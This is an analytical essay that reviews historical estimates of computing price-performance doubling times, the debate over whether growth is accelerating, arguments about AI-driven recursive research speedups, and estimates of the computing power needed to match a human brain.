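In his November 2002 paper, Tuomi argued that the popular versions of Moore's law had never been valid. A month later, the journalist Dylan Tweney described the paper in *Does Moore's Law still hold true?* and reported that none of the variants matched the data. Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* announced that Kurzweil would debate the law of accelerating returns with Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton at a Stanford University conference in September 2003. Tuomi addressed Kurzweil directly in a second paper in 2003, *Kurzweil,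 Moore, and Accelerating Change*.

Tuomi wanted to show that a few months' difference in the doubling time matters. His example compared one-year and three-year doublings over forty years. With the slower growth, he wrote, a buyer would need 100 million chips to get as many transistors as the faster growth would put on one. The arithmetic is correct, but one year and three years are the extremes. The more common choice, between 18 months and two years, makes a difference of about 100 times over the same period.

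#### Transistors

In April 2002 Intel's website still credited Moore with predicting that the number of transistors on a chip would double every 18 months, and claimed that the law held true. Tuomi tested this with figures from the same web page. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have raised that to about 1.5 billion by 2000, but that year's Pentium 4 had 42 million. Intel later removed the specific doubling times from the page.

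In *More on Moore's Law* (2001), the physicist Alfred Brenner had pointed out a similar mismatch in *Physics Today*. The magazine had printed a curve of Intel's chips with a doubling time of about 26 months, but the caption described a fourfold increase every three years, which is a doubling time of 18 months.

The evidence fits the two-year figure that Moore gave in 1975 much better. The growth from 2,250 transistors to 42 million is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24 to 25 months. Tuomi objected that the growth was irregular. By his estimates, the doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, 33 months after the 80386 processor arrived in the 1980s, and 54 months across the processors from the Pentium to the Pentium II. In 1997, the Pentium II had about two-fifths of the transistors that doubling every two years since 1971 would have produced. That shortfall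 is large for a chip designer, but it is only 1.3 doublings, which put Intel less than three years behind schedule after 26 years.

A more serious problem is that the later transistor counts include a lot of memory. In June 1998 Intel introduced a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it sold a version with 19 million, because it had put fast memory on the same piece of silicon. The count more than doubled in one summer without comparable progress in manufacturing. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were also memory, so the close match with Moore's two-year doubling time may be partly luck.

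In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, David Burg and Jesse Ausubel later looked at density, the number of transistors per unit of area, which leaves out growth in chip size. They found that the density of Intel processors from 1959 to 2013 fits a curve with two S-shaped phases. Growth along an S-shaped curve eventually slows, so it has no constant doubling time. This supports Tuomi's complaint about irregular growth, although an average over several decades can still describe the past well.

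#### Speed

Tuomi also collected the MIPS ratings of Intel's processors from 1971 to 1995. They rose about tenfold in the first ten years, a doubling time of slightly more than three years, and the best fit for the next ten years had about the same rate. After Intel introduced the 80286 in 1982, the ratings didn't rise for three and a half years.

These figures are evidence against the claim that processors double in speed every 18 months, but they may understate the rate of progress. Intel sold at least ten varieties of the 80386, some designed to save power or money. A trend line through all the varieties is lower than one through only the fastest.

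Kurzweil's example gives about the same doubling time for speed, 36 months. On this point the two men's numbers hardly disagree.

#### Price

Only the claim about price matters for the AGI forecasts, and Tuomi's evidence on this is weaker than he thought. He reviewed studies of quality-adjusted computer prices. Gregory Chow had found that mainframe rental prices fell 21 percent a year from 1960 to 1965. For personal computers, Robert Gordon reported a fall of 30 percent a year from 1981 to 1987, and Berndt and Griliches reported 28 percent from 1982 to 1988. Tuomi concluded that someone writing around 1990 could have argued that prices were falling 20 to 30 percent a year, which he converted into a halving every 45 or 32 months.

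These conversions are wrong because he applied the growth formula to a falling price. A price that falls 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls 30 percent a year halves in 23 months. Both are still longer than 18 months, so the correction doesn't change his conclusion about what people knew around 1990.

Tuomi's conclusion about the late 1990s is less secure. Berndt, Ellen Dulberger and Rappaport had estimated that desktop computer prices fell 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi gave this as a halving every 24 months and judged that the popular claim of a halving every 18 months had failed again. But a price that falls 41 percent a year halves in 16 months, faster than the popular claim. He also cited a study by Ariel Pakes, who found that prices fell only about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, or halved every 45 months. Computer prices in those years fell either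 faster than the popular claim or much more slowly, depending on which study we trust.

Tuomi concluded more broadly that nobody knew how to measure quality-adjusted prices properly, and the other studies he cited support this. One team estimated the fall in the price of computer processors from 1972 to 1984 in two ways. A hedonic index gave 19.2 percent a year, which implies a doubling time of 39 months. An index that followed the prices of identical models gave 8.5 percent a year, which implies a doubling time of almost eight years.

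But these price indexes don't measure calculations per dollar, which is what Kurzweil was talking about. The best evidence on that at the time was Nordhaus's, which showed a doubling time of 19 months. Tuomi mentioned in a footnote that he was preparing a separate paper on Nordhaus's work.

#### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied that the disputed figures measure different things. He was right, and this settles most of the argument, because transistor counts can double every 24 months, processor speed every 36 months and price-performance every 20 months at the same time.

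In *Moore's law and the economics of semiconductor price trends*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2003) noted that Moore's predictions imply a price only when combined with other assumptions. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. If the cost of making a chip stays the same, the cost per transistor halves every two years. If the cost of making a chip rises by 10 percent a year, the cost per transistor takes 33 months to halve.

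The reply is less effective as a defence of Moore's law, because Tuomi had separated the versions himself and complained that other people mixed them up. One of his examples was the semiconductor industry's own 2001 roadmap, which defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but used a three-year doubling time in its near-term microprocessor forecasts.

In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling made the same kind of mistake when he drew a lesson from the dispute. He wrote that the data tend to show a doubling time "perhaps closer to three years", whichever version of the law one uses, and that this matters a great deal for Kurzweil's long-term predictions. But three years is the figure for processor speed, and Kurzweil's predictions used speed per dollar. If speed per dollar also took three years to double, the difference would matter, because a millionfold increase would take 60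 years instead of the 30 it takes at 18 months per doubling.

Kurzweil's distinction doesn't answer Tuomi's argument about why the growth should continue. Steady exponential growth resembles money in a savings account, where the next year's interest depends only on the current balance. Tuomi thought the chip industry had never worked like this. It had repeatedly run out of customers and then found new ones, first through digital clocks and calculators, then through larger computers, the IBM personal computer in the mid-1980s and the internet in the mid-1990s. He wrote that exponential growth in the real world "usually ends when it starts to matter". If he is right, the industry was lucky to find new customers each time, and an average doubling time for the past several decades is no assurance that it will find them again. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't predict when the growth will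 end, and people who had predicted the end at any of those earlier points would have been wrong.

### Doubling times in circulation around 2000

The table lists the main figures that a reader could have found at the time or calculated from published data. An asterisk marks a doubling time converted from a yearly rate or a total gain. For falling prices, the doubling time is how long it takes for the same money to buy twice as much.

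| Source | Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Components on the most complex chips | Forecast made in 1975 | 24 months |
| Brenner | Transistors on Intel processors | Early 1970s to late 1990s | 26 months |
| Tuomi | MIPS ratings of Intel processors | 1971–1995 | Slightly over 36 months |
| Chow | Quality-adjusted mainframe rents | 1960–1965 | 35 months* |
| Gordon | Quality-adjusted personal computer prices | 1981–1987 | 23 months* |
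| Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport | Quality-adjusted desktop computer prices | 1976–1989 | 42 months* |
| Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport | Quality-adjusted desktop computer prices | 1994–1999 | 16 months* |
| Moravec | MIPS per $1,000 | 1940–1980 | 24 months* |
| Nordhaus | Computing power per constant dollar | 1900–2001 | 28–32 months* |
| Nordhaus | Computing power per constant dollar | 1940–2001 | 19 months* |
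| Kurzweil | MIPS per dollar, two computers | 1967–2003 | 20 months* |
| Kurzweil | Speed per unit of cost | Around 2000 | 12 months |
| Bostrom | Computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar | Assumption for his forecast | 18 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of quantity, but the choice of period also matters. Nordhaus's two figures come from the same research, but the longer doubling time includes the first four decades of the twentieth century. He found that computing improved only about tenfold in the hundred years before the Second World War. His 2007 data show a gain of 7.1 trillion times from 1850 to 2006, an average of one doubling every 44 months. None of these averages is wrong, but a forecaster who expected postwar conditions to continue had good reason to use the 19-month figure.

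Trends measured over short periods are even less reliable. The economist Bruce Grimm calculated that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35 percent a year between 1985 and 1996, which means they halved every 19 months. But Tuomi noted that the fall was 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995. Prices would take more than five years to halve at the 1988 rate and less than eight months at the 1995 rate, so a forecast based on a single year would depend heavily on which year was chosen.

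Later evidence supports a doubling time of a little over a year and a half for price-performance since about 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series of MIPS per dollar to 2014, and AI Impacts calculated that it had risen by 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, which means it doubled every 19 months. Much of the data in that series came from Moravec, so Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 20 months, which they based on McCallum's separate list of prices, is a better check.

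Bostrom's assumption of 18 months was therefore close to the long-run average for MIPS per dollar, and somewhat optimistic if FLOP/s are the right unit. Kurzweil assumed 12 months, much faster than the average, because he believed growth had sped up. Over twenty years, doubling every 12 months gives about 160 times as much computing per dollar as doubling every 19 months.

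## Whether the doubling time was itself shrinking

Kurzweil believed that the doubling time had been getting shorter for a century, and Moravec believed it had been getting shorter since about 1980. If they were right, the long-run average of 19 months was already out of date in 2000, and forecasts based on it would give dates that were too late.

### Moravec's version and Kurzweil's

Moravec wrote that computing power doubled every two years in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s, when he was writing. According to the caption to his chart of 150 machines, a thousandfold gain in power per unit of cost used to take 20 years but by then took 10.

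According to Kurzweil, speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year in the 1990s. When he plotted 49 machines on a logarithmic chart, the points curved upward instead of forming the straight line he had expected. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, which he called double-exponential growth.

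Moravec dated the end of two-year doublings to about 1980, and Kurzweil to 1966. But they agreed about the 1990s, and so did Bostrom, who wrote that the most recent data points indicated a doubling time as short as twelve months, though he still used 18 months in his own forecast.

In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil illustrated the acceleration by saying that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000, and that the industry now added another one every day. This was true of the late 1990s, but it isn't evidence that the doubling time had changed, because any steady exponential adds more each day as its level rises. With a fixed doubling time of 18 months, the daily gain reaches one MIPS per $1,000 once machines offer about 800 MIPS per $1,000.

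### Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil explained the acceleration with a small mathematical model. Its clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He called the computing speed that a unit of money buys V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers W. He assumed that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers:

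V = c₁W

He also assumed that better computers help engineers to learn faster, for example through computer-aided design, so that knowledge grows in proportion to V:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time of 0.693/(c₁c₂). Knowledge and computing each increase the other, but that alone doesn't make the doubling time shrink.

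To get the acceleration, Kurzweil added the resources that society spends on computation, N, and assumed that they also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the number of computers as well as their quality, so

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W is no longer constant. It rises in step with spending, and the solution has an exponential inside another exponential:

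W ∝ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had solved the same equations incorrectly. He called his formula a double exponential, but its exponent is proportional to t², so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. The error didn't affect his dates, because he took those from a curve fitted to data.

Kurzweil thought his assumptions were conservative. He argued that innovations such as better circuit and processor designs multiply each other's effects, whereas in his model knowledge only adds to computing power. But he also assumed that each improvement is as easy to find as the one before, which is optimistic.

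The result depends heavily on assumptions about how knowledge grows. Kurzweil's appendix also considers the equation dW/dt = W^a, where W is knowledge. If a is even slightly greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected this equation because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the trends fitted a double exponential.

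### The fitted curve

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the machines of the twentieth century is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The exponent is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000, so the curve rises 14.4 orders of magnitude in a century. Its slope in any year gives the doubling time.

| Year | Computing per $1,000 on the curve | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 cps | 4.1 years |
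| 1950 | About 1 cps | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion cps | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | About 10^17 cps | 0.9 years |

On the curve, the doubling time halves every 57 years. It averages 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950 and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966, which matches Kurzweil's summary well. For the 1990s the curve gives about 15 months, compared with the 12 he quoted, and the doubling time doesn't reach 12 months until 2015.

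Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second (cps) and used the curve to predict the dates of three milestones. The table compares his dates with those a fixed doubling time would give, starting from the same level in 2000.

| Milestone | Kurzweil's curve | Fixed at the curve's 2000 rate (14.5 months) | Fixed at 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2026 | 2035 |
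| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2046 | 2061 |
| Ten billion human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2066 | 2087 |

Future acceleration brings the first date forward by only three years. Most of the difference between 2023 and 2035 comes from assuming that the doubling time had already fallen to 14 or 15 months by 2000, a claim about the past that we can check. Further acceleration matters much more for the 2049 milestone.

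The curve also changes its unit of calculation. Kurzweil wrote that his data for 2000 and later assume the calculations in a neural network, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations on a Pentium. He valued this advantage at about six years of progress. The change could matter a lot, since his own 2003 notebook computer delivered 500 MIPS per $1,000, while the curve gives about 14,500 for that year. A series that switches to a cheaper kind of calculation in its latest years will appear to accelerate even if the price-performance of ordinary computers isn't improving any faster.

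The model also doesn't explain the curve. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending on computation. On the fitted curve, that growth rate rises only 3.4-fold in a hundred years, so spending would have to have risen 3.4-fold too, or 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The world would then have spent nearly $300 billion a year on computation in 1905, decades before the first electronic computer. Spending actually grew far faster than 1.2 percent a year, so in his model the doubling time should have fallen much more than the curve shows. The equations must leave out something that slowed progress.

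### Acceleration, a break or a good decade

Nordhaus found a different pattern in his own data. A single change of trend in 1940, from slow progress to very fast, fits so well that he called its statistical significance "off the chart". When he allowed the trend to change every decade, he found two more significant breaks, a slowdown in 1960 and a renewed speedup in 1980.

Nordhaus also listed the average cost of computing power for representative machines around several dates, and we can use these averages to calculate a doubling time for each decade.

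| Period | Doubling time from Nordhaus's representative machines | Average doubling time on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1940 | None (the cost rose slightly) | 38 months |
| 1940–1950 | 18 months | 28 months |
| 1950–1960 | 30 months | 25 months |
| 1960–1970 | 18 months | 22 months |
| 1970–1980 | 41 months | 20 months |
| 1980–1990 | 16 months | 17 months |
| 1990–2000 | 14 months | 15 months |

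The two columns agree closely for the last two decades. Moravec and Kurzweil were right that computing improved unusually fast in the 1990s, and that finding doesn't depend on a special choice of machines. But Nordhaus's figures don't show the doubling time falling steadily before then. Computing improved nearly as fast in the 1940s as in the 1980s, and more slowly in the 1970s than in any other decade since the war.

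These decade figures are sensitive to the choice of machines. If the machines chosen for 1980 had offered ten times as much computing for the money, the doubling time would be 19 months for the 1970s and 29 months for the 1980s, and the speed-up between those decades would become a slowdown. A tenfold difference is plausible because the early machines on his list differ so widely. His regressions, which use all the machines, place the slow period across both the 1960s and the 1970s, so its timing also depends on the method.

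This scatter makes it hard to detect acceleration after the war. Kurzweil's curve falls below a straight line drawn between its 1940 and 2000 values by at most a factor of about nine, in the early 1970s. When a few dozen machines differ from one another by more than that, the line can fit them about as well as the curve.

Over the whole century, the sag reaches a factor of about 140, which is much easier to see. Most of the evidence for Kurzweil's curve therefore comes from combining the slow prewar period with the fast postwar one. A single increase in the growth rate around 1940 would produce the same contrast. The prewar data are also the worst. Kurzweil's curve implies a gain of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus's representative machines show no gain.

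The fast growth of the 1990s may also have had a temporary cause. Nordhaus pointed out that microprocessor makers had moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle. If each generation brought the same fourfold gain, this change alone would have cut the doubling time from 18 months to 12. But companies may not have been able to shorten the cycle again, so the doubling time might have stayed at 12 months or gone back to 18.

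#### A statistical test

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the growth more formally. They used Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee's database of storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each measured with and without accounting for cost. Five of its six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-breaking machines, so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines wouldn't matter.

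Nagy and colleagues found that good machines tend to appear close in time to other good machines, which violates ordinary regression's assumption that each machine's distance from the trend is independent of its neighbours' distances. They allowed for this and fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter, λ. Growth is exponential if λ is zero, while a negative λ means that the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point performance would be infinite. The best-fitting λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected a constant doubling time.

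This supports Moravec and Kurzweil against anyone who thinks that a single exponential describes the past hundred years or more. It doesn't show that they had the right kind of acceleration. Nagy and colleagues compared three alternatives to the exponential:

- In a power law, the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a finite date.
- In a double exponential, which is Kurzweil's form, it falls by the same percentage each year and never reaches zero.
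- In a piecewise exponential, it changes once and then stays constant.

Each fit was scored with a measure that penalizes extra parameters. The piecewise exponential did better than the power law in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the power law in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three confidently. The curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely after it. Even assuming the power law, the date at which it predicts infinite performance was too uncertain to be meaningful.

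The three forms give very different forecasts, so this limitation is serious for anyone who wants a date. The test is also not fully independent, because much of Koh and Magee's series on computing per dollar came from Moravec.

#### What counts as exponential

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber reviewed the issue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014), they traced part of Kurzweil's dispute with Tuomi to the word "exponential". Tuomi used it strictly, for growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used it loosely, for growth that looks roughly straight on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil replied that his computers of 1967 and 2003 proved Tuomi wrong, but the comparison refuted only linear progress, which Tuomi had never proposed.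 Two machines give only an average doubling time, so they can't show whether it changed between those years.

The loose sense also makes it easy to apply the trend to everything. Kurzweil had written that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially, and Muehlhauser and Rieber found several that weren't:

- Processor clock speed stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected it to 2016 from an industry roadmap of 2002, and real processors fell far short.
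- The capacity of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, had quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it only doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once.
- Hard drives became more expensive for a time after floods in Thailand damaged the factories in October 2011, and prices had been comparatively flat since.

In their data, by contrast, computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They didn't report that the growth rate was rising, and they questioned how much longer the trend could last.

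### Doublings made by machines

The doubling time could also shrink in future for a reason that no chart of past machines would show. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a revised version of an essay from 1996, opened by asking what happens to a two-year doubling time "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, reasoned that a doubling takes two years of work. If the researchers are computer programs, a computer that is twice as fast lets them do two years' work in one year. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

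2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

By this reasoning, computing power becomes infinite four years after machines match human researchers. Faster computers bring both a larger gain and faster researchers to achieve it, so this is close to the case dW/dt = W² that Kurzweil rejected.

Hanson replied on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996), he objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computing doubles every two subjective years. Another participant (1996) answered that once machines are as intelligent as people, greater speed is enough. That is a fair answer about smartness, because Yudkowsky's argument starts from machines that can already do the research, but it leaves open whether research time determines the doubling time.

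For chips, at least some of the time goes into physical work. Engineers have to build factories, make the chips and test them, and none of this gets faster just because the designers think faster. Suppose half of a two-year doubling is thinking and half is physical work. With machine researchers, the first doubling takes 24 months, the next 18, then 15, then 13.5, and the doubling time never falls below 12 months. Ten doublings take 12 years, instead of just under four by Yudkowsky's reasoning. Machine researchers might also find ways to build factories faster, so 12 months is not a fixed limit. But computing power no longer becomes infinite unless the physical work also speeds up without limit.

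Leitl (1996), in the same thread, denied that computing power was still doubling every two years. He thought the industry was already close to saturation and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected parallel machines to bring one more jump before chips reached the limits of photolithography, which prints circuits with light. Further progress would then have to wait for nanotechnology. He was wrong about saturation, as the 1990s showed, but right that progress can depend on a new manufacturing method.

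#### Harder discoveries

A deeper problem with Yudkowsky's premise, and with Kurzweil's model, is that research effort wasn't fixed while the industry doubled computing power every two years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. Suppose a technology gets one percent better while research effort stays the same. If the absolute rate of improvement also rises by one percent, the doubling time stays constant. If the rate rises by more, the doubling time shrinks, and if it rises by less, the doubling time gets longer.

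Kurzweil's basic model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. According to earlier research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the figure for semiconductors is well below 1, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. If so, the industry needed much of its extra spending just to keep the doubling time from getting longer, which would explain why the doubling time didn't fall sharply even though spending grew rapidly.

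Yudkowsky's argument implies an elasticity of 2. He assumes 1 for the existing technology, which gives the steady doubling, and adds another 1 because the researchers speed up along with the computers. The doubling time shrinks only if the total is above 1. If the existing technology contributes 0.3 and faster researchers contribute 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the doubling time gets longer, even though machines do the research. If they contribute 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 1.3 and the doubling time shrinks. So Yudkowsky was right that machine researchers could cause acceleration, but their faster thinking doesn't guarantee it.

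#### The same loop in software

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about software. Forethought, a research group, argues that AI systems improving their own software could advance especially fast because manufacturing wouldn't limit them. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do this research, it will be possible to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

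In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), however, the economist Phil Trammell points out that two research teams may make the same discovery, and the duplicate is worth almost nothing. Doubling every input to research therefore needn't double its pace. This is a good objection to counting copies of researchers, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's original argument, in which each researcher thinks faster.

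Software research can also have slow steps. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes whose computing requirements add together, only one of which AI can improve. As that process needs less computing, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, so the acceleration is temporary. The arithmetic is the same as for the chip factory. Shortages of experimental computing power, data or human judgment could have a similar effect.

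They also roughly estimated whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single overall score. They calculated that a self-sustaining loop would require each extra point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That is too low, although they found ample evidence that the figure had been rising.

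Two researchers who co-wrote the paper called the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do. They thought bottlenecks might make an acceleration fade, but they didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate measures how quickly AI programs would improve with a fixed amount of computing power, so even a result above 15 percent would not show that the price-performance of hardware was doubling faster.

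## Brain equivalence: turning computing power into a date

A trend can tell us when $1,000 will buy a thousand times as much computing as it does now, but not when it will buy as much as a brain does. For that we also need a threshold, the computing speed judged sufficient to match a brain, and a budget. Call the threshold T, the budget in thousands of dollars B, and today's price-performance per $1,000 P₀. If price-performance doubles every d years, the budget buys a brain's worth of computing after t years, where

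t = d × log₂(T / (B × P₀))

P₀ and d come from price lists and benchmarks. The budget is a choice, and Moravec chose about $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. The threshold has to be estimated from what we know about the brain and is by far the least certain of the four.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, was one of the few parts of the nervous system that people understood well enough to imitate in a program. Moravec had spent years writing robot vision programs that did something similar, so he used the retina to estimate how many instructions per second a computer would need to match a given amount of nerve tissue.

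About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each one signals differences in light, over space or time, in one small patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. So matching the retina takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

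or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec then scaled this up by volume. He took the human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10^14 instructions per second. The scaling factor is rough even on his own measurements. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. But a factor of three is less than two doublings, so it hardly affects the date.

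Moravec's figure allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He meant efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of about a thousand neurons at a time, as an edge detector does for a patch of retina. His threshold is therefore the speed a brain-like machine would need if programmers already knew what each group of neurons did.

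Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, had roughly matched Kasparov with 1/30 of the computing power Moravec attributed to a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody had measured this efficiency, and if it were 1/3,000, the same match would support a threshold a hundred times higher. The estimate doesn't depend on the chess argument, and *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) gives the same derivation without it.

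Moravec also compared speed with memory. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. The brain would then hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is about the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. This is also weak evidence, because Moravec attributed the ratio in computers to customers' choices between speed and memory, and gave several examples of machines that depart from it, such as audio processors and data archives.

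### Sandberg's objections

In the commentaries by Hanson and others on Moravec's paper, Sandberg wrote that the estimates of brain capacity looked fairly robust, but that extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain was very uncertain. The retina is highly optimized and has a repetitive structure. It also has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing.

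Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing program to compare it with. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into most nerve tissue. But he thought the figure could also be too low, because evolution had more freedom in the rest of the brain, where tissue doesn't need to be transparent, and may have found better solutions there.

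Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because the retina and the brain are built differently. He estimated from neuron counts that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. The smaller ratio lowers the threshold to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, so by this argument Moravec's figure was too large.

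Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. He argued that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize useful computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that evolution optimized all parts of the brain about equally well, which Sandberg had questioned.

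Sandberg instead counted signals in the cortex. Its 30 billion cells seem to form columns of about 100 neurons, with each column representing a single state, so there are on the order of 10^8 columns. If each column connects to about 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link, and one instruction to handle each signal, matching the cortex takes 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's threshold.

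Moravec didn't think counting switching events was a useful way to measure computation, because the same result can take many events in one structure and few in another. He wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He was right in principle, since an engineer who knows what a circuit computes can often get the same result with much less work. But nobody knew what most of the cortex computed, so applying his method required assuming that the cortex resembles the retina.

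### Kurzweil and Bostrom count connections

Kurzweil gave separate thresholds for two levels of detail. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he put the computing needed to reproduce the function of every brain region at about 10^16 calculations per second, the figure behind his date of 2023. His 2001 essay had reached nearly the same number by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second. To simulate the important details of every neuron and connection, he multiplied

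10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19 calculations per second

The thousandfold difference comes from how much of a neuron's behaviour is worth copying.

Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure is Moravec's. For the upper one, Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much above this but might be far below it, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from the noise. If much of the brain's activity is redundant in this way, a program could leave out the redundant activity.

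He also answered the objection that the retina is atypical. Detecting edges is simpler than thinking, so evolution and learning have probably optimized it more thoroughly. The retina should then have less redundancy than the cortex, so scaling up from it should not underestimate the brain's computing power.

As Bostrom himself pointed out, the first human-level AI may need the higher figure. To get by with 10^14 operations per second, programmers would have to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that takes much less computing power. If they can only learn how to do that by first building a whole brain neuron by neuron, human-level AI will already exist by then.

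Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. With a doubling time of 12 months, he expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower threshold in 2004 and the upper one in 2015. With a doubling time of 18 months, he expected 2008 and 2024. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get machines that fast. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower threshold.

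The same postscript contains a much higher estimate. The Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute had just started, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer running at 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, but scaling up to the 10^11 neurons in his original estimate gives ten times more. He treated his figure as an upper bound that the project would establish if it succeeded, because it was modelling neurons in far more detail than he thought an intelligent machine would need.

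Bostrom didn't assume that superintelligence would arrive as soon as the hardware was available. In his last postscript, from 2008, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

### Later estimates

More research did not narrow the range. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a study of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. They worked out the requirements for several levels of detail, from groups of neurons down to molecules. Researchers still don't know which level is enough and, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), will have to find out by experiment. A biophysically detailed model of the whole brain, running in real time, would need an exascale computer, which does at least 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 10,000 times Moravec's threshold and, at 18 months per doubling, would take about 20 more years to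 reach.

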